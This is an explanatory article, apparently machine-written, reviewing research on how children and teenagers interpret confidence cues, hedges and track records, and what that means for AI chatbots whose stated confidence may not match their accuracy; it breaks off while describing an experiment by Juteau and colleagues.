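# How children and teenagers interpret confidence and hedging in AI answers

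## What confidence, hedging and calibration mean in a child's conversation with an AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary sentences, and the wording usually suggests how sure the answer is. If a nine-year-old asks which planet has the most moons, the assistant might write "The answer is Saturn" or "I'm not sure, but I think it's Saturn." Both replies are correct, but an adult would probably copy the first and check the second. Developmental psychologists have studied whether children notice this kind of difference and act on it, but mostly with human speakers. How well the wording reflects the chance that the answer is right depends on the model.

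Many children now ask AI chatbots questions like this. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 57% had used a chatbot to search for information (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used a chatbot or an AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

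Few children and teenagers have a clear idea of what they are talking to. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones. That survey item simplifies a little, because a model can be more likely to be right on one question than on another. Some trace of this difference can show in its answers, which is the only reason its hedges are worth reading.

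### The terms

Psychologists call anyone who gives a child information an **informant**, and the term can also apply to a machine. A **confidence cue** is anything that shows how sure the informant is. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) lists several such cues, including words ("I know" or "I think"), tone, volume, speed of speech, facial expressions, and gestures such as a shrug. A text chatbot can show confidence only through words, while a voice assistant can also use tone.

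A **hedge** is wording that marks an answer as less than certain, such as "I think", "maybe" or "it might be". "I don't know" differs from a hedge because it gives no answer. **Justified ignorance**, known in research papers as virtuous ignorance, means saying that nobody could know the answer when that is true, as with the number of leaves on all the world's trees.

An informant's **track record** is the set of right and wrong answers the child has seen it give. **Selective trust** is the child's tendency to believe or ask some informants rather than others, based on a track record, a confidence cue or something less relevant, such as a familiar accent. **Overtrust** means accepting an informant's answers more often than their accuracy warrants.

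Adults believe confident people more readily than hesitant ones, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Birch and colleagues point out that this habit has some basis, because people's confidence tends to rise with their knowledge. It fails when a speaker's confidence doesn't match their knowledge.

### Calibration

**Calibration** is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. It is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose two speakers, Ada and Ben, answer the same ten questions. Each gets eight right, says "I'm sure" five times and hedges five times.

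| Speaker | "I'm sure" and right | "I'm sure" and wrong | Hedged and right | Hedged and wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 of 10 |

A child who counted only right answers, or only how often each of them sounded sure, would rate Ada and Ben as equals. The difference appears when the child compares how often each was right when sure and when hedging. Ada was right every time she said "I'm sure" and three times in five when she hedged. Ben was right four times in five either way, so his "I'm sure" carries no information about whether he is right. A child who believed the sure answers and looked up the hedged ones would catch both of Ada's mistakes but only one of Ben's, with the same number of lookups.

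*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual engineering definition of calibration. A model attaches a confidence p̂, between 0 and 1, to each answer, and it is calibrated if the answers with confidence p̂ have a probability p̂ of being right. For example, about 45 in 100 of the answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be right.

By this definition, Ben would be perfectly calibrated if he said "I'm 80% sure" about ten answers and eight were right, but the child would have no idea which two to doubt. Birch and colleagues use the psychologists' stricter definition, in which a well-calibrated person is confident when informed and hesitant when not. A child likewise needs an assistant to hedge mostly on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

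### Four steps from the model to the child

A model's uncertainty reaches a child through a chain of four steps:

1. The model has certain odds of being right on this particular question.
2. It produces words that express those odds well or badly. These words, or a number in their place, are its **stated confidence**.
3. The child takes the words to mean something about how far to rely on the answer.
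4. The child believes the answer, doubts it, asks somebody else, or copies it into the homework.

A failure at any one of these four steps loses the signal, and each step fails at least some of the time.

Researchers can't read a model's confidence directly, so they estimate it, often by asking the model the same question many times and checking whether its answers agree. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) sampled extra responses, had another model judge which of them contradicted the original sentence, and subtracted the contradicting share from one. If one in ten of the extra responses contradicted "Saturn", the confidence would be 0.9. The estimate is imperfect because a model that repeats the same mistake every time still gets a high score.

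Using that measure, Liu and Cohan tested whether models' hedges keep a steady meaning. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they calculated the average confidence behind each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". A model could pass even if it used a phrase differently from people, for example by consistently saying "perhaps" when it was nearly certain.

Within one set of questions, the phrases kept their meanings fairly well. For GPT-5, the average confidence associated with a phrase differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the same averages were off by 0.26. Different hedges also often stood for much the same confidence. Much of the consistency in how phrases ranked came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between phrase rankings on different question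 sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when the unhedged sentences were left out. So a reader can probably learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "probably" or "I think". The labs have since released newer models, and there are training methods designed to correct this fault.

The people who build a chatbot can also choose how confident it sounds, regardless of how likely it is to be right. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 could do this with a slider, which ranged from "I'm not sure, but..." to "The answer is...". In the version for older students, a separate bar from 0 to 100 showed how confident the model was in its response. One middle-school student, who had built a chatbot to give wrong answers on purpose, turned its confidence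 "way up", reasoning that such a bot has to seem sure it is right even when it isn't.

Even if the words fit the odds, the listener has to interpret them, and interpretations vary widely even among adults. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. Interpretation also depends on the subject. Adults took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, though the two were equally common.

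People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Someone who says "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be certain that you did and just be being polite. A child has to learn all this from examples, and many of the hedges a child hears from teachers and parents must be polite ones. Birch and colleagues note that children can tell "know" apart from "think" and "guess" by about age four. Knowing how much doubt each word expresses takes much more learning.

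Some encouraging evidence from human teachers suggests that children also act on how confident they think a speaker is. *Trust comes when you admit what you don't know* (Kushnir, Sobel and Sabbagh, 2022) describes experiments in which an adult taught four-year-olds made-up words. When the adult sounded confident, the children learned a word in one go. When the adult said something like "hmm, I'm not sure, I think this is called a...", recordings of the children's brain activity indicated that they remembered the event but did not learn the word.

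The same result shows what a badly placed hedge costs. If the adult had been right about the word, the child would have missed a true fact for no reason. Something similar happens to adults who use AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper, *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026)

 reviews an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedging made users accept fewer of a system's answers without making the users any more accurate.

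Engineers can improve a model's probability estimates and the words it uses to express them, but that won't change how a seven-year-old understands "it might be". Teaching children what "might" means won't help if the model uses the word at random.

### The two-informant experiment

Most of the evidence on children's selective trust comes from one design, in which a child meets two informants who differ in some way and then has to choose between them. *Development of strategic social information seeking* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2021) calls this the conflicting sources paradigm.

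A selective trust experiment begins with a history phase, in which the child watches two informants. In the classic version, as *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes it, one informant names familiar objects correctly and the other gets them wrong. Researchers interested in confidence vary how sure the informants seem. In an experiment by Birch and colleagues, children watched a video of a man asking two women what was inside four covered boxes. One woman nodded and said "It's a rabbit for sure." The other shrugged and said slowly, "maybe a puppy?" For some children, the video showed that both women had looked inside the boxes. For the rest, it showed that neither had.

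Two kinds of test trial follow. On an "endorse" trial, the informants give conflicting answers to something new, and the child says which answer is right. Birch and colleagues had the women call an unusual animal a "Modi" or a "Toma". The names are invented, so the child cannot know the answer and has to judge by the speaker. On an "ask" trial, the child sees another strange animal and picks which woman to ask about it, before either has spoken.

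The researchers also swapped the roles, so that each woman played the confident part for about half the children. The precaution was useful because the children unexpectedly preferred one of the women.

A child who chooses at random between two informants sides with each about half the time, so researchers test whether children's choices differ from 50%. The difference is often modest. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) found that four- and five-year-olds who had seen no history phase sided with the confident speaker on 59% of trials. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) found 73% at the same ages. Both results are statistically reliable, but children still sided with the hesitant speaker on many trials, so "children prefer confident informants" describes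 a tendency across a group.

Individual children are less consistent than group averages suggest. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of whether children and adults trust a teacher or the internet, cites work in which the same child chose differently on similar tasks, or on the same task on another day. The order of presentation or a wish to be silly could affect the choice. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice is also ambiguous, because a child who picks the hesitant woman may value her caution or may be avoiding the other woman. They ran further experiments to separate these explanations and found that children were much slower to credit justified hedging than to mark down unjustified confidence.

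A child using a chatbot, by contrast, usually has only one informant and decides whether to believe it. A child who prefers a confident woman to a hesitant one might still accept a hedged answer when it is the only one available. The hesitant women also shrugged, slowed down and let their voices rise, all at once, whereas a typed "I think" has no gesture or tone of voice. The experiments are good evidence of what children can pick up when doubt is obvious, but children probably pick up less from two words at the start of a line of text.

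## Which signs of doubt children can read at each age

Researchers have to test words, shrugs and tone of voice separately to find out how children interpret each sign of doubt. Two-year-olds respond to a shrug, but children may be eight before they reliably treat "I think" as more certain than "I guess".

A child may turn away from a speaker who sounds unsure because the speaker seems awkward or lower in status, without concluding that the speaker might not know the answer. Most experiments record only which speaker the child sides with, so they show that children notice doubt but not whether they infer a lack of knowledge from it. That inference needs a separate test, and the children who pass it are older.

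### Gestures and faces

The earliest evidence comes from imitation. Birch, Akmal and Frampton (2010) found that two-year-olds were more likely to copy a new action from an adult who looked confident, for example by standing upright, than from one who shrugged. *That's thee, uuh blicket!* (White, Nilsen and colleagues, 2019) cites a similar result at the same age by Brosseau-Liard and Poulin-Dubois (2014). The adults showed doubt with their faces and bodies, so the children did not have to understand hedging words.

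By six, children also notice when a speaker's expression doesn't match their words. In an experiment described on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, an adult looked into a red box and told children to search there for a toy. The adult's expression matched the advice only some of the time, and six-year-olds, the oldest group, quickly noticed the mismatch. A cartoon assistant that smiles broadly while saying "I'm not sure" might confuse them in a similar way, though the experiment used videos of a real adult.

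### "Know", "think" and "guess"

Psychologists often use a hiding game to test how children understand verbs such as "know" and "think". In *Lexical and prosodic cues in the comprehension of relative certainty* (Moore, Harris and Patriquin, 1993), two puppets gave clues about which of two boxes held an object. One puppet might say "know" and the other "think", and the child had to pick a box.

Moore, Bryant and Furrow (1989) tested children aged three to eight on the verbs "know", "think" and "guess". Three-year-olds chose at random between "know" and "think". Four-year-olds favoured "know" more often than chance but made some mistakes. Children did not correctly rank "think" above "guess" until age eight.

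Yet three-year-olds react to "I think" in some situations. In Jaswal and Malone (2007), an adult gave objects unlikely names, such as "spoon" for something that looked like a key. Three-year-olds believed her less often when she said "I think this is a spoon" than when she said "This is a spoon." White and colleagues cite this experiment, along with one by Sabbagh and Baldwin (2001), as evidence that three- and four-year-olds favour speakers who express certainty.

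In the spoon experiment, as in a chatbot conversation, children did not have to choose between two speakers. But the object looked like a key, so they had a competing belief, and the hedge may only have made it easier for them to trust what they saw. A child who asks a chatbot which planet has the most moons usually has no competing belief, so the same "I think" could have less effect.

### Tone, "uhh" and pauses

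Results for tone of voice are less consistent. In one experiment, Moore and colleagues tested 30 children at each age from three to six. The puppets' statements differed either in the verb or in whether the pitch fell or rose at the end. In English, falling pitch tends to sound sure, and rising pitch can sound like a question. Three-year-olds used neither cue reliably. Four-year-olds trusted falling pitch more than rising pitch, while five- and six-year-olds went by the verb and ignored the pitch.

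Moore and colleagues then varied verb and pitch together, with 40 children at each age from three to five. This time the four-year-olds could tell "know" from "think" but did not use pitch. The five-year-olds used both, and pitch modified the verb's effect. The two experiments disagree on whether four-year-olds use pitch, so the exact age at which children start using it is uncertain.

 In both, though, the five-year-olds relied mainly on the verb.

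Hübscher, Esteve-Gibert and colleagues (2017) give tone and gesture a larger role in *Intonation and gesture as bootstrapping devices in speaker uncertainty*. They studied how sensitive three- to five-year-olds are to words, intonation and gesture as signs of uncertainty. By "bootstrapping", they mean that tone and gesture help children work out what uncertain speech means. If that is right, a child who meets hedges mainly in typed text misses some of the help children normally get in learning what hedges mean.

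White and colleagues tested "uhhh" on its own. Two puppets named familiar objects, one fluently ("This is a plane") and the other with a pause filler lasting over a second ("This is a uhhh plane"). The puppets then used the same made-up name for two different unfamiliar objects, and the child had to say which object the name belonged to. Over the first two trials, 31 three- and four-year-olds chose the fluent puppet's object 63% of the time. The preference disappeared in two more trials with the same puppets.

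A repeat with 31 four-year-olds and only two trials also found a preference for the fluent puppet. The experimenter had told these children that one of the "girls" knew a lot and the other didn't, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. When the experimenter later asked whether the girls had talked in a funny way, ten children mentioned the "uhhh", but only three of them said it meant the girl "didn't know as much". Children may understand more than they volunteer, but these children acted on a sign of doubt that few of them explained as a lack of knowledge.

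Children can also use "uh" without judging the speaker. People tend to say it before a rare word or a new topic, and Orena and White (2015) cite evidence that children aged two and a half already use it to predict what a speaker is about to name. In a further experiment, White and colleagues taught 62 three- and four-year-olds new words, some of them after an "uh", and the children later recognised those words as well as the others. In the work by Kushnir and colleagues, by contrast, four-year-olds failed to learn a word when the adult said outright that she wasn't sure. Children seem to give a stumble much less weight than a stated doubt.

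None of these experiments isolated a silent pause.

### "Might", "must" and "will"

AI assistants also hedge with modal verbs. Ozturk and Papafragou (2015) say these verbs convey what is possible or necessary given the available evidence, and give examples such as "It may rain tomorrow."

Children notice large differences in strength between modal verbs at a younger age than small differences. Hirst and Weil (1982), in *Acquisition of epistemic and deontic meaning of modals*, found this pattern when they gave children aged three to six and a half two contradictory statements about where a peanut was. They found it again when the statements were orders from two teachers about which room a puppet should go to.

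Noveck, Ho and Sera (1996), in *Children's understanding of epistemic modals*, repeated the peanut game with 32 five-year-olds, using "is", "has to" and "might". The children usually chose the container that went with the stronger-sounding word. "Is" was the strongest of the three, so a chatbot's plain "The answer is Saturn" sounds surer to a five-year-old than "The answer has to be Saturn", even though it contains no special marker of confidence.

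A child could succeed at this game just by learning that "might" sounds weak, so Noveck and colleagues ran another experiment. Each pair had one true and one false modal statement, and in half the pairs the true statement used the weaker word. Five-year-olds did better than chance, and seven-year-olds routinely picked the true statement. No age group systematically preferred a false statement because it sounded stronger. So by seven, children understand what these words imply as well as how forceful they sound.

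Armstrong (2020), in *Children's epistemic inferences through modal verbs and prosody*, found a similar upper age with a different method. Children aged three to seven had to choose between "might" and "will", or between two ways of saying "might" that differed only in tone. The youngest were above chance on the words and near chance on the tone. Performance on tone improved quickly after four, and by seven the children made almost no mistakes on either. They did better with positive content than with negative content, so a test with only pleasant examples could overestimate how well children will read a hedge about bad news.

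Five-year-olds may understand "might" and "must" better than their answers show. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Children's on-line processing of epistemic modals* (2016), their gaze differed between the two words, but they were much less accurate than adults at judging whether the sentences were true. When a child uses an assistant, these judgements matter more than where the child looks.

"Must" is also ambiguous because it can express a duty ("you must tidy up") or a conclusion ("it must be Saturn"). In *If they must, they will*, Cournane and Veselinović review research on English in which three-year-olds favoured the duty reading and five-year-olds strongly favoured the conclusion reading. Their own experiment tested the equivalent verb in Bosnian/Croatian/Serbian.

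Psychologists disagree about whether the youngest children have the idea that "might" expresses. In one test with three containers, the experimenter hides one reward in a container that stands alone and another in one of a pair, so a child who wants to be certain of a reward should pick the lone container. In *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, Leahy, Huemer and colleagues followed up a report that children between two and a half and three could succeed at a four-container version. They reproduced the success, but it did not extend to the three-container task, and it weakened when the children had more trials.

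*Even 3-and 4-year-olds master some modal reasoning tasks* reports better results. Children chose between an action that must lead to a reward and one that might, and even three-year-olds did well in some tasks where they controlled the outcome. Neither side tested whether children understood a hedged answer. Still, if three-year-olds can tell "is" from "might be" only under favourable conditions, a designer shouldn't count on "might" to make them cautious.

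### Probability words and percentages

None of the experiments above tested "probably", "unlikely" or a percentage, so they don't show at what age children understand these terms. Going by the pattern Hirst and Weil found, children would probably tell "definitely" from "possibly" well before they can tell "probably" from "possibly". Children also learn the difference between "think" and "guess" late, which suggests that fine distinctions take until eight or later.

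Children can connect uncertain language with uncertain events somewhat earlier. McLoughlin and colleagues gave 120 four- and five-year-olds a confident or an uncertain explanation of what caused something, along with evidence that the cause worked either every time or only some of the time. Five-year-olds could match a confident claim to a cause that always worked. When the cause was unreliable, an accurate but uncertain claim helped children draw the right conclusion. This suggests that five-year-olds can use a hedge that fits the facts, although understanding "70% likely" is harder.

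Percentages are harder to interpret. To use "I'm 70% sure", a child has to know what a percentage is and understand that about three in ten similar answers would be wrong. England's national curriculum introduces percentages in Year 5, at ages nine to ten, and the Common Core standards used in many American states introduce them in grade 6, at eleven to twelve. Before then, a child may know only that 90 is more than 70. Even a teenager who can calculate a percentage may not think of a single answer about Saturn as one of many.

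Children's difficulty telling one hedge from another may matter less than it seems. Liu and Cohan found that whether a model hedges at all is more informative than which hedge it uses, so a child who can only tell "It's Saturn" from "It might be Saturn" can still pick up the more dependable part of the signal.

### From sounding unsure to not knowing

The most direct test of what children infer is in a University of Ottawa doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues Guiding Children's Selective Social Learning* (Fobert, 2024). Fobert tested 84 children, 43 aged three to five and 41 aged six to eight. The children watched videos of two women naming pictures. One woman raised a finger and said things like "Oh I know, that's a dress!" The other shrugged and said things like "Hmm, I guess that's a book." The children could not see the pictures, so they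 did not know who was right.

The experimenter then showed the child 12 cards, each with a picture and a written name, and said the two women had written the names. Four names were right, four were wrong (such as a flower labelled "pen") and four were invented words for unfamiliar objects. The child put each card in the envelope of the woman they thought had written it. A child who thinks confident people know more should give the right names to the confident woman and the wrong names to the hesitant one.

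The six- to eight-year-olds did this more often than not. They attributed 66% of the right names to the confident woman and 60% of the wrong ones to the hesitant woman. The younger group attributed 58% of the right names to the confident woman, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and guessed at random on the wrong ones.

Fobert also asked who knew a lot of insect names, who shared her toys, who could swim and so on. The older children credited the confident woman only with knowing more words. The younger children showed no reliable pattern.

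This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, in which much younger children preferred confident speakers. Fobert checked whether the preschoolers had missed the cues. Twenty-six four- and five-year-olds, most from outside the main sample, watched the same videos and then chose which woman to learn new words from. They chose the confident one on an average of 3.65 out of 5 trials. So children of this age noticed the difference and used it, even though the preschoolers in the main study did not reliably expect the confident woman to be right.

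A fair estimate is that children start reading these signs of doubt at around five or six, but the boundary between preschoolers and schoolchildren is not firm. Under Fobert's originally planned analysis, the younger group's result for right names was statistically significant. The 12 five-year-olds attributed 69% of the right names to the confident woman, close to the older children's figure, while three- and four-year-olds were near 50%. Memory could also have affected the results. In a separate sample of four- and five-year-olds who saw the same videos, 13 of 41 could not answer both of two memory questions at the end of a session of similar length. The children were mostly white and from well-off Canadian families.

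It is unclear why young children choose the confident woman if they don't think she knows more. Fobert suggests that they may be responding to status or dominance. Niceness does not seem to explain it, since four- to six-year-olds in a study Fobert cites by Bergstra and colleagues (2018) preferred confident speakers even when those speakers were mean. Young children may also take confidence as a sign about the present answer and not much about the person. Fobert cites Juteau and colleagues for evidence that four- and five-year-olds treat it this way when they learn words.

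That last possibility would be good for designers of assistants, because a hedge is meant to warn a child about one answer, and the child can heed it without judging what the assistant knows in general. The card task measures opinions about the speaker, so a four-year-old could fail it and still use a hedge correctly. Older children might instead decide that an assistant that often hedges doesn't know much.

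### What text and synthetic speech leave out

Typed text lacks facial expressions, shrugs, pitch and the spoken "uhh", including the cues that the youngest children respond to. A chatbot can type "um", but White and colleagues tested only the spoken sound. Most children under six can't read a chatbot's answer, so the children who see typed hedges are mostly old enough to understand "think" and "might". Younger children are more likely to hear an assistant's answer than read it, either from a smart speaker or from a parent reading aloud.

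The pitch and pauses of a synthetic voice may have nothing to do with how likely its answer is to be right. An experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied verb and pitch together suggests that a five-year-old may take the hedge in "I think it's Saturn" less seriously if the voice ends it with the same falling pitch as "It's Saturn". A voice assistant may also fall silent because the internet connection is slow, and a child could mistake that for doubt. White and colleagues cite evidence that adults think a speaker is less likely to know an answer that follows an "um" or "uh".

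Most of the early successes also relied on several cues together. White and colleagues note that earlier experiments typically combined spoken doubt with shrugs and uncertain faces, and the women in Fobert's videos did the same. These results don't show that children can recognize doubt from a written hedge alone. The hiding games provide better evidence for words because the verb could be the only difference between two statements, though the child still heard a weak statement right next to a strong one.

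Each age below is the youngest at which a group of children responded reliably to a cue, which means many individual children of that age will still miss it.

| Confidence cue | Earliest age of reliable response | Can text or voice carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shrug, posture, facial expression | 2 | Neither; needs a visible speaker or character |
| "I think this is..." against "This is..." | 3, when the claim looks wrong to the child | Both |
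| "Uhhh" before a word | 3 to 4 | Voice; typed "um" untested here |
| "Know" against "think" | 4 | Both |
| "Think" against "guess" | 8 | Both |
| Falling against rising pitch | 4 or 5; results conflict | Voice, if the pitch fits the doubt |
| Silent pause | Not tested separately | Voice, but delays can imitate it |
| "Will" against "might" | 3; almost no mistakes by 7 | Both |
| "Is" or "has to" against "might" | About 5; logical meaning by 7 | Both |
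| Tone that strengthens or weakens "might" | After 4; almost no mistakes by 7 | Voice |
| "Probably", "unlikely" | Not tested in these experiments | Both |
| Percentages | Not tested in these experiments; schools teach them from about 9 to 12 | Both |
| Several cues together, taken as a sign of what the speaker knows | 6 to 8, perhaps 5 | Text carries only the words; voice adds tone |

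## What children do when a confident speaker has been wrong

A speaker's past mistakes are better evidence of reliability than how sure the speaker sounds. From about age five, children tend to side with a hesitant person who has been right over a confident person who has been wrong. Four-year-olds are split between the two, and three-year-olds keep track of mistakes only in simple cases. Children also have to notice the mistakes, which is easy when an adult calls a spoon a duck and much harder when a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong.

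### Track record alone

The earliest of these experiments did not test the effect of confidence. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with a total of 119 three- and four-year-olds. In the first, children watched a film in which two strangers named three familiar objects. One stranger was always right and the other was always wrong. The strangers then gave conflicting names for objects the children didn't know. Four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to be right again, chose to ask that speaker for information, and believed the answers. Three-year-olds showed no reliable preference.

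In the second experiment, the unreliable speaker made no mistakes but admitted not knowing the names of familiar objects. This time the three-year-olds also preferred the speaker who knew. In the third, children extended their trust to nonverbal information as well as words.

Koenig and Harris thought three-year-olds might struggle because they don't yet understand that people can hold false beliefs. They can make sense of somebody who doesn't know a word, but perhaps not of somebody who sincerely gets it wrong. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, considered the simpler explanation that the younger children had trouble remembering which speaker was which. They gave 41 children an easier version of the task, in which the two women wore different-coloured shirts and kept the same seats, the experimenter referred to each by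 her shirt, and each woman named four familiar objects instead of three.

With this help, three-year-olds did prefer the woman who was always right. Eighteen of the children had failed every question on a false-belief test, and they still beat chance overall. That counts against the false-belief explanation, though Pasquini and colleagues caution that their test was hard and that other researchers have found a link.

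They also varied how often each woman was right, and ran a second experiment with 57 more children. The table shows the share of trials on which children accepted the name that the more accurate woman gave a new object. Guessing would give 50%.

| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 68% | 80% |
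| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 3 of 4 against 0 of 4, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 3 of 4 against 1 of 4 | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one woman had a perfect record. Once both had made a mistake, they chose more or less at random, even if one had been right three times and the other never. When the experimenter asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some children objected that both were. They seem to have judged a speaker to be bad at answering after a single mistake.

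Four-year-olds beat chance in every row, so they must have noticed something about how often each woman was wrong. Their preference was weak when the women's records were close. When one woman had given three right answers and the other had given one, they showed no preference about whom to ask (53%).

Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether four-year-olds count mistakes or judge the proportion of answers that are wrong. When both speakers answer four questions, the two methods give the same ranking. They would give different rankings for an AI assistant, which answers far more questions than most people a child asks. An assistant that gets 95% of 200 questions right makes ten mistakes, while an older brother who gets two of four questions wrong makes only two. A child who only counted mistakes would trust the brother more.

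Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that even three-year-olds remembered which speaker had been accurate and still preferred that speaker up to a week later. In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) also compared children's trust in a familiar teacher and an unfamiliar one. Children started out trusting the familiar teacher more, but this preference weakened if she turned out to be the less accurate of the two, particularly among five-year-olds. A child who talks to an AI assistant every day might similarly start out inclined to believe it and trust it less after catching some mistakes.

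### Wrong about whales

None of those speakers sounded especially sure or unsure. In a study of 96 four- and five-year-olds, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues set confidence against track record by making the confident speaker the unreliable one. The half of the children who weren't shown the speakers' track records sided with the confident woman on 59% of trials.

The other 48 children first watched two women talk about a whale, a duck, a cow and a frog. One woman said "Oh, I know!", raised a finger, looked pleased with herself and announced that whales live in the ground. The other shrugged, looked puzzled and said she guessed that whales live in the water. For all four animals, the confident woman was wrong and the hesitant woman was right.

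In the same manner as before, the women then gave conflicting answers about four animals that few young children know, such as a lanternfish and a pygmy sloth. One called the fish a lanternfish and the other called it a paddlefish, and the experimenter asked the child which it was.

Children who had seen the history phase sided with the confident woman on 41% of trials, reliably below chance. This figure fell by about two percentage points with each extra month of age. The younger half, aged from four to just over five, sided with her 49% of the time, no different from guessing. The older half, all under six, did so 32% of the time. Age made no difference in the group with no history phase, so the older children had not simply lost interest in confidence.

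Forgetting doesn't explain the younger children's results. At the end, 35 of the 48 children could say which woman had been right about the familiar animals. Eight younger and five older children couldn't, and the link with age grew stronger when Brosseau-Liard and colleagues left these 13 out.

The researchers offer two explanations. Four-year-olds may not realise that a record of right answers is better evidence than a confident manner, or they may realise it but find the confident manner hard to ignore. If the second is right, young children might find a typed "I'm sure" easier to discount than the confidence of a woman with a raised finger and a satisfied smile, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't include typed answers.

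The test also gave children very strong reasons to doubt the confident woman. She was wrong all four times about facts that most preschoolers know, yet five-year-olds still believed her on about a third of trials. Commercial assistants rarely do so badly, and a child who had caught one in a single error would have much weaker grounds for doubt.

Fobert found a similar change at around five with a different task and a wider age range. In a second experiment, 87 children aged three to eight watched videos like those in the hidden-picture experiment, but this time they could see the pictures. When the picture showed a tree, the confident woman might say "Oh I know, that's a shoe!" and the hesitant one "Hmm, I guess that's a tree." The hesitant woman named all five pictures correctly. Fobert had the confident woman name one correctly so that children wouldn't take her for a liar.

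The children then did the envelope task, guessing which woman had written each right or wrong name. Seeing five pictures was enough to reverse what six- to eight-year-olds expected of the confident woman. They gave her only 23% of the right names and 86% of the wrong ones, while children of the same ages who could not see the pictures had given her 66% of the right names and 40% of the wrong ones.

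The three- to five-year-olds assigned 61% of the wrong names to the confident woman, above chance, and 44% of the right ones, not reliably different from guessing. These averages again combine two quite different groups. The 13 five-year-olds answered much like the schoolchildren (23% of the right names and 83% of the wrong ones), while the three- and four-year-olds were close to 50% on both.

The three-year-olds' failure is a little surprising, because three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' study could tell a woman who was right four times out of four from one who was right once, and the speakers in Fobert's videos had almost the same records. The confident manner may have drawn the children toward the inaccurate speaker. Guessing who wrote a label may also be harder than choosing whom to believe.

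The schoolchildren in Fobert's study drew wider conclusions from accuracy than from confidence. They credited a confident speaker only with knowing more words. When they could see who was right, they credited the accurate woman with knowing more words and more facts, and with being kinder, but not with having more skills, such as being able to swim. Generalising like this could mislead a child about an AI model, because being good at naming animals is weak evidence that a model can give the date of a battle.

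### When there is only one speaker

In all of these experiments, children who stopped trusting one speaker could turn to another, which a child using a chatbot often can't do. *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the chatbot situation, with 118 three-year-olds and a machine that played music.

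An experimenter showed the child two blocks and said which one was better at starting the machine. She said either that she really knew or that she was just guessing, and then left the room. Some children chose a block straight away, and 85% of them followed her advice. For others, an assistant first tried both blocks. In one version, the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked all six times. Only 15% of these children chose the recommended block.

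The experimenter came back with two new blocks and said she knew which was better. About 80% of the children who had seen her earlier advice fail followed her new advice. They had dropped her first claim when it proved false but still trusted her. Whether she had sounded sure the first time made no clear difference.

Gelpí and colleagues compared these choices with a mathematical model of an ideal listener. When a speaker makes a mistake, the listener can learn that she is less knowledgeable than she seemed, that her "I know" means less than it seemed to, or both. In the model, a speaker with good self-knowledge expresses certainty that matches what she knows with probability 1 − δ, where δ is small. A speaker without it sounds sure or unsure at random, with probability 0.5 each. The researchers then removed one or both kinds of learning from the model and checked which version best fitted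 the children's choices.

The full model fitted the adults' data best. A version that learns about the speaker's knowledge but assumes every "I know" is true fitted data from four-year-olds in an earlier experiment by Bridgers and colleagues (2016). For three-year-olds, that version fitted barely better than one that learns nothing about the speaker. In a new experiment with 145 four-year-olds, however, the version that learns nothing fitted best. Gelpí and colleagues think this may be because the competing models made very similar predictions there.

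A preschooler may well reject an assistant's wrong answer and then believe the next one. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether children think better of a speaker who was wrong but had admitted to guessing.

### Does confidence belong to the speaker or to the answer?

Each woman in the whale videos was either confident throughout or hesitant throughout, whereas a well-calibrated assistant would sound sure about some answers and unsure about others. If children take hesitation as a sign that the speaker is generally ignorant, they could also doubt the answers the assistant is sure about.

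Juteau and colleagues tested this with 51 four- and five-year-olds. As in Fobert's first experiment, children watched a confident woman and a hesitant one name five pictures that the children couldn't see. The women then gave different made-up names for unfamiliar objects. In the consistent condition, each woman stayed as confident or hesitant as before. In the inconsistent condition, they swapped, so the woman who had been saying "Oh I know" now said "I... guess".

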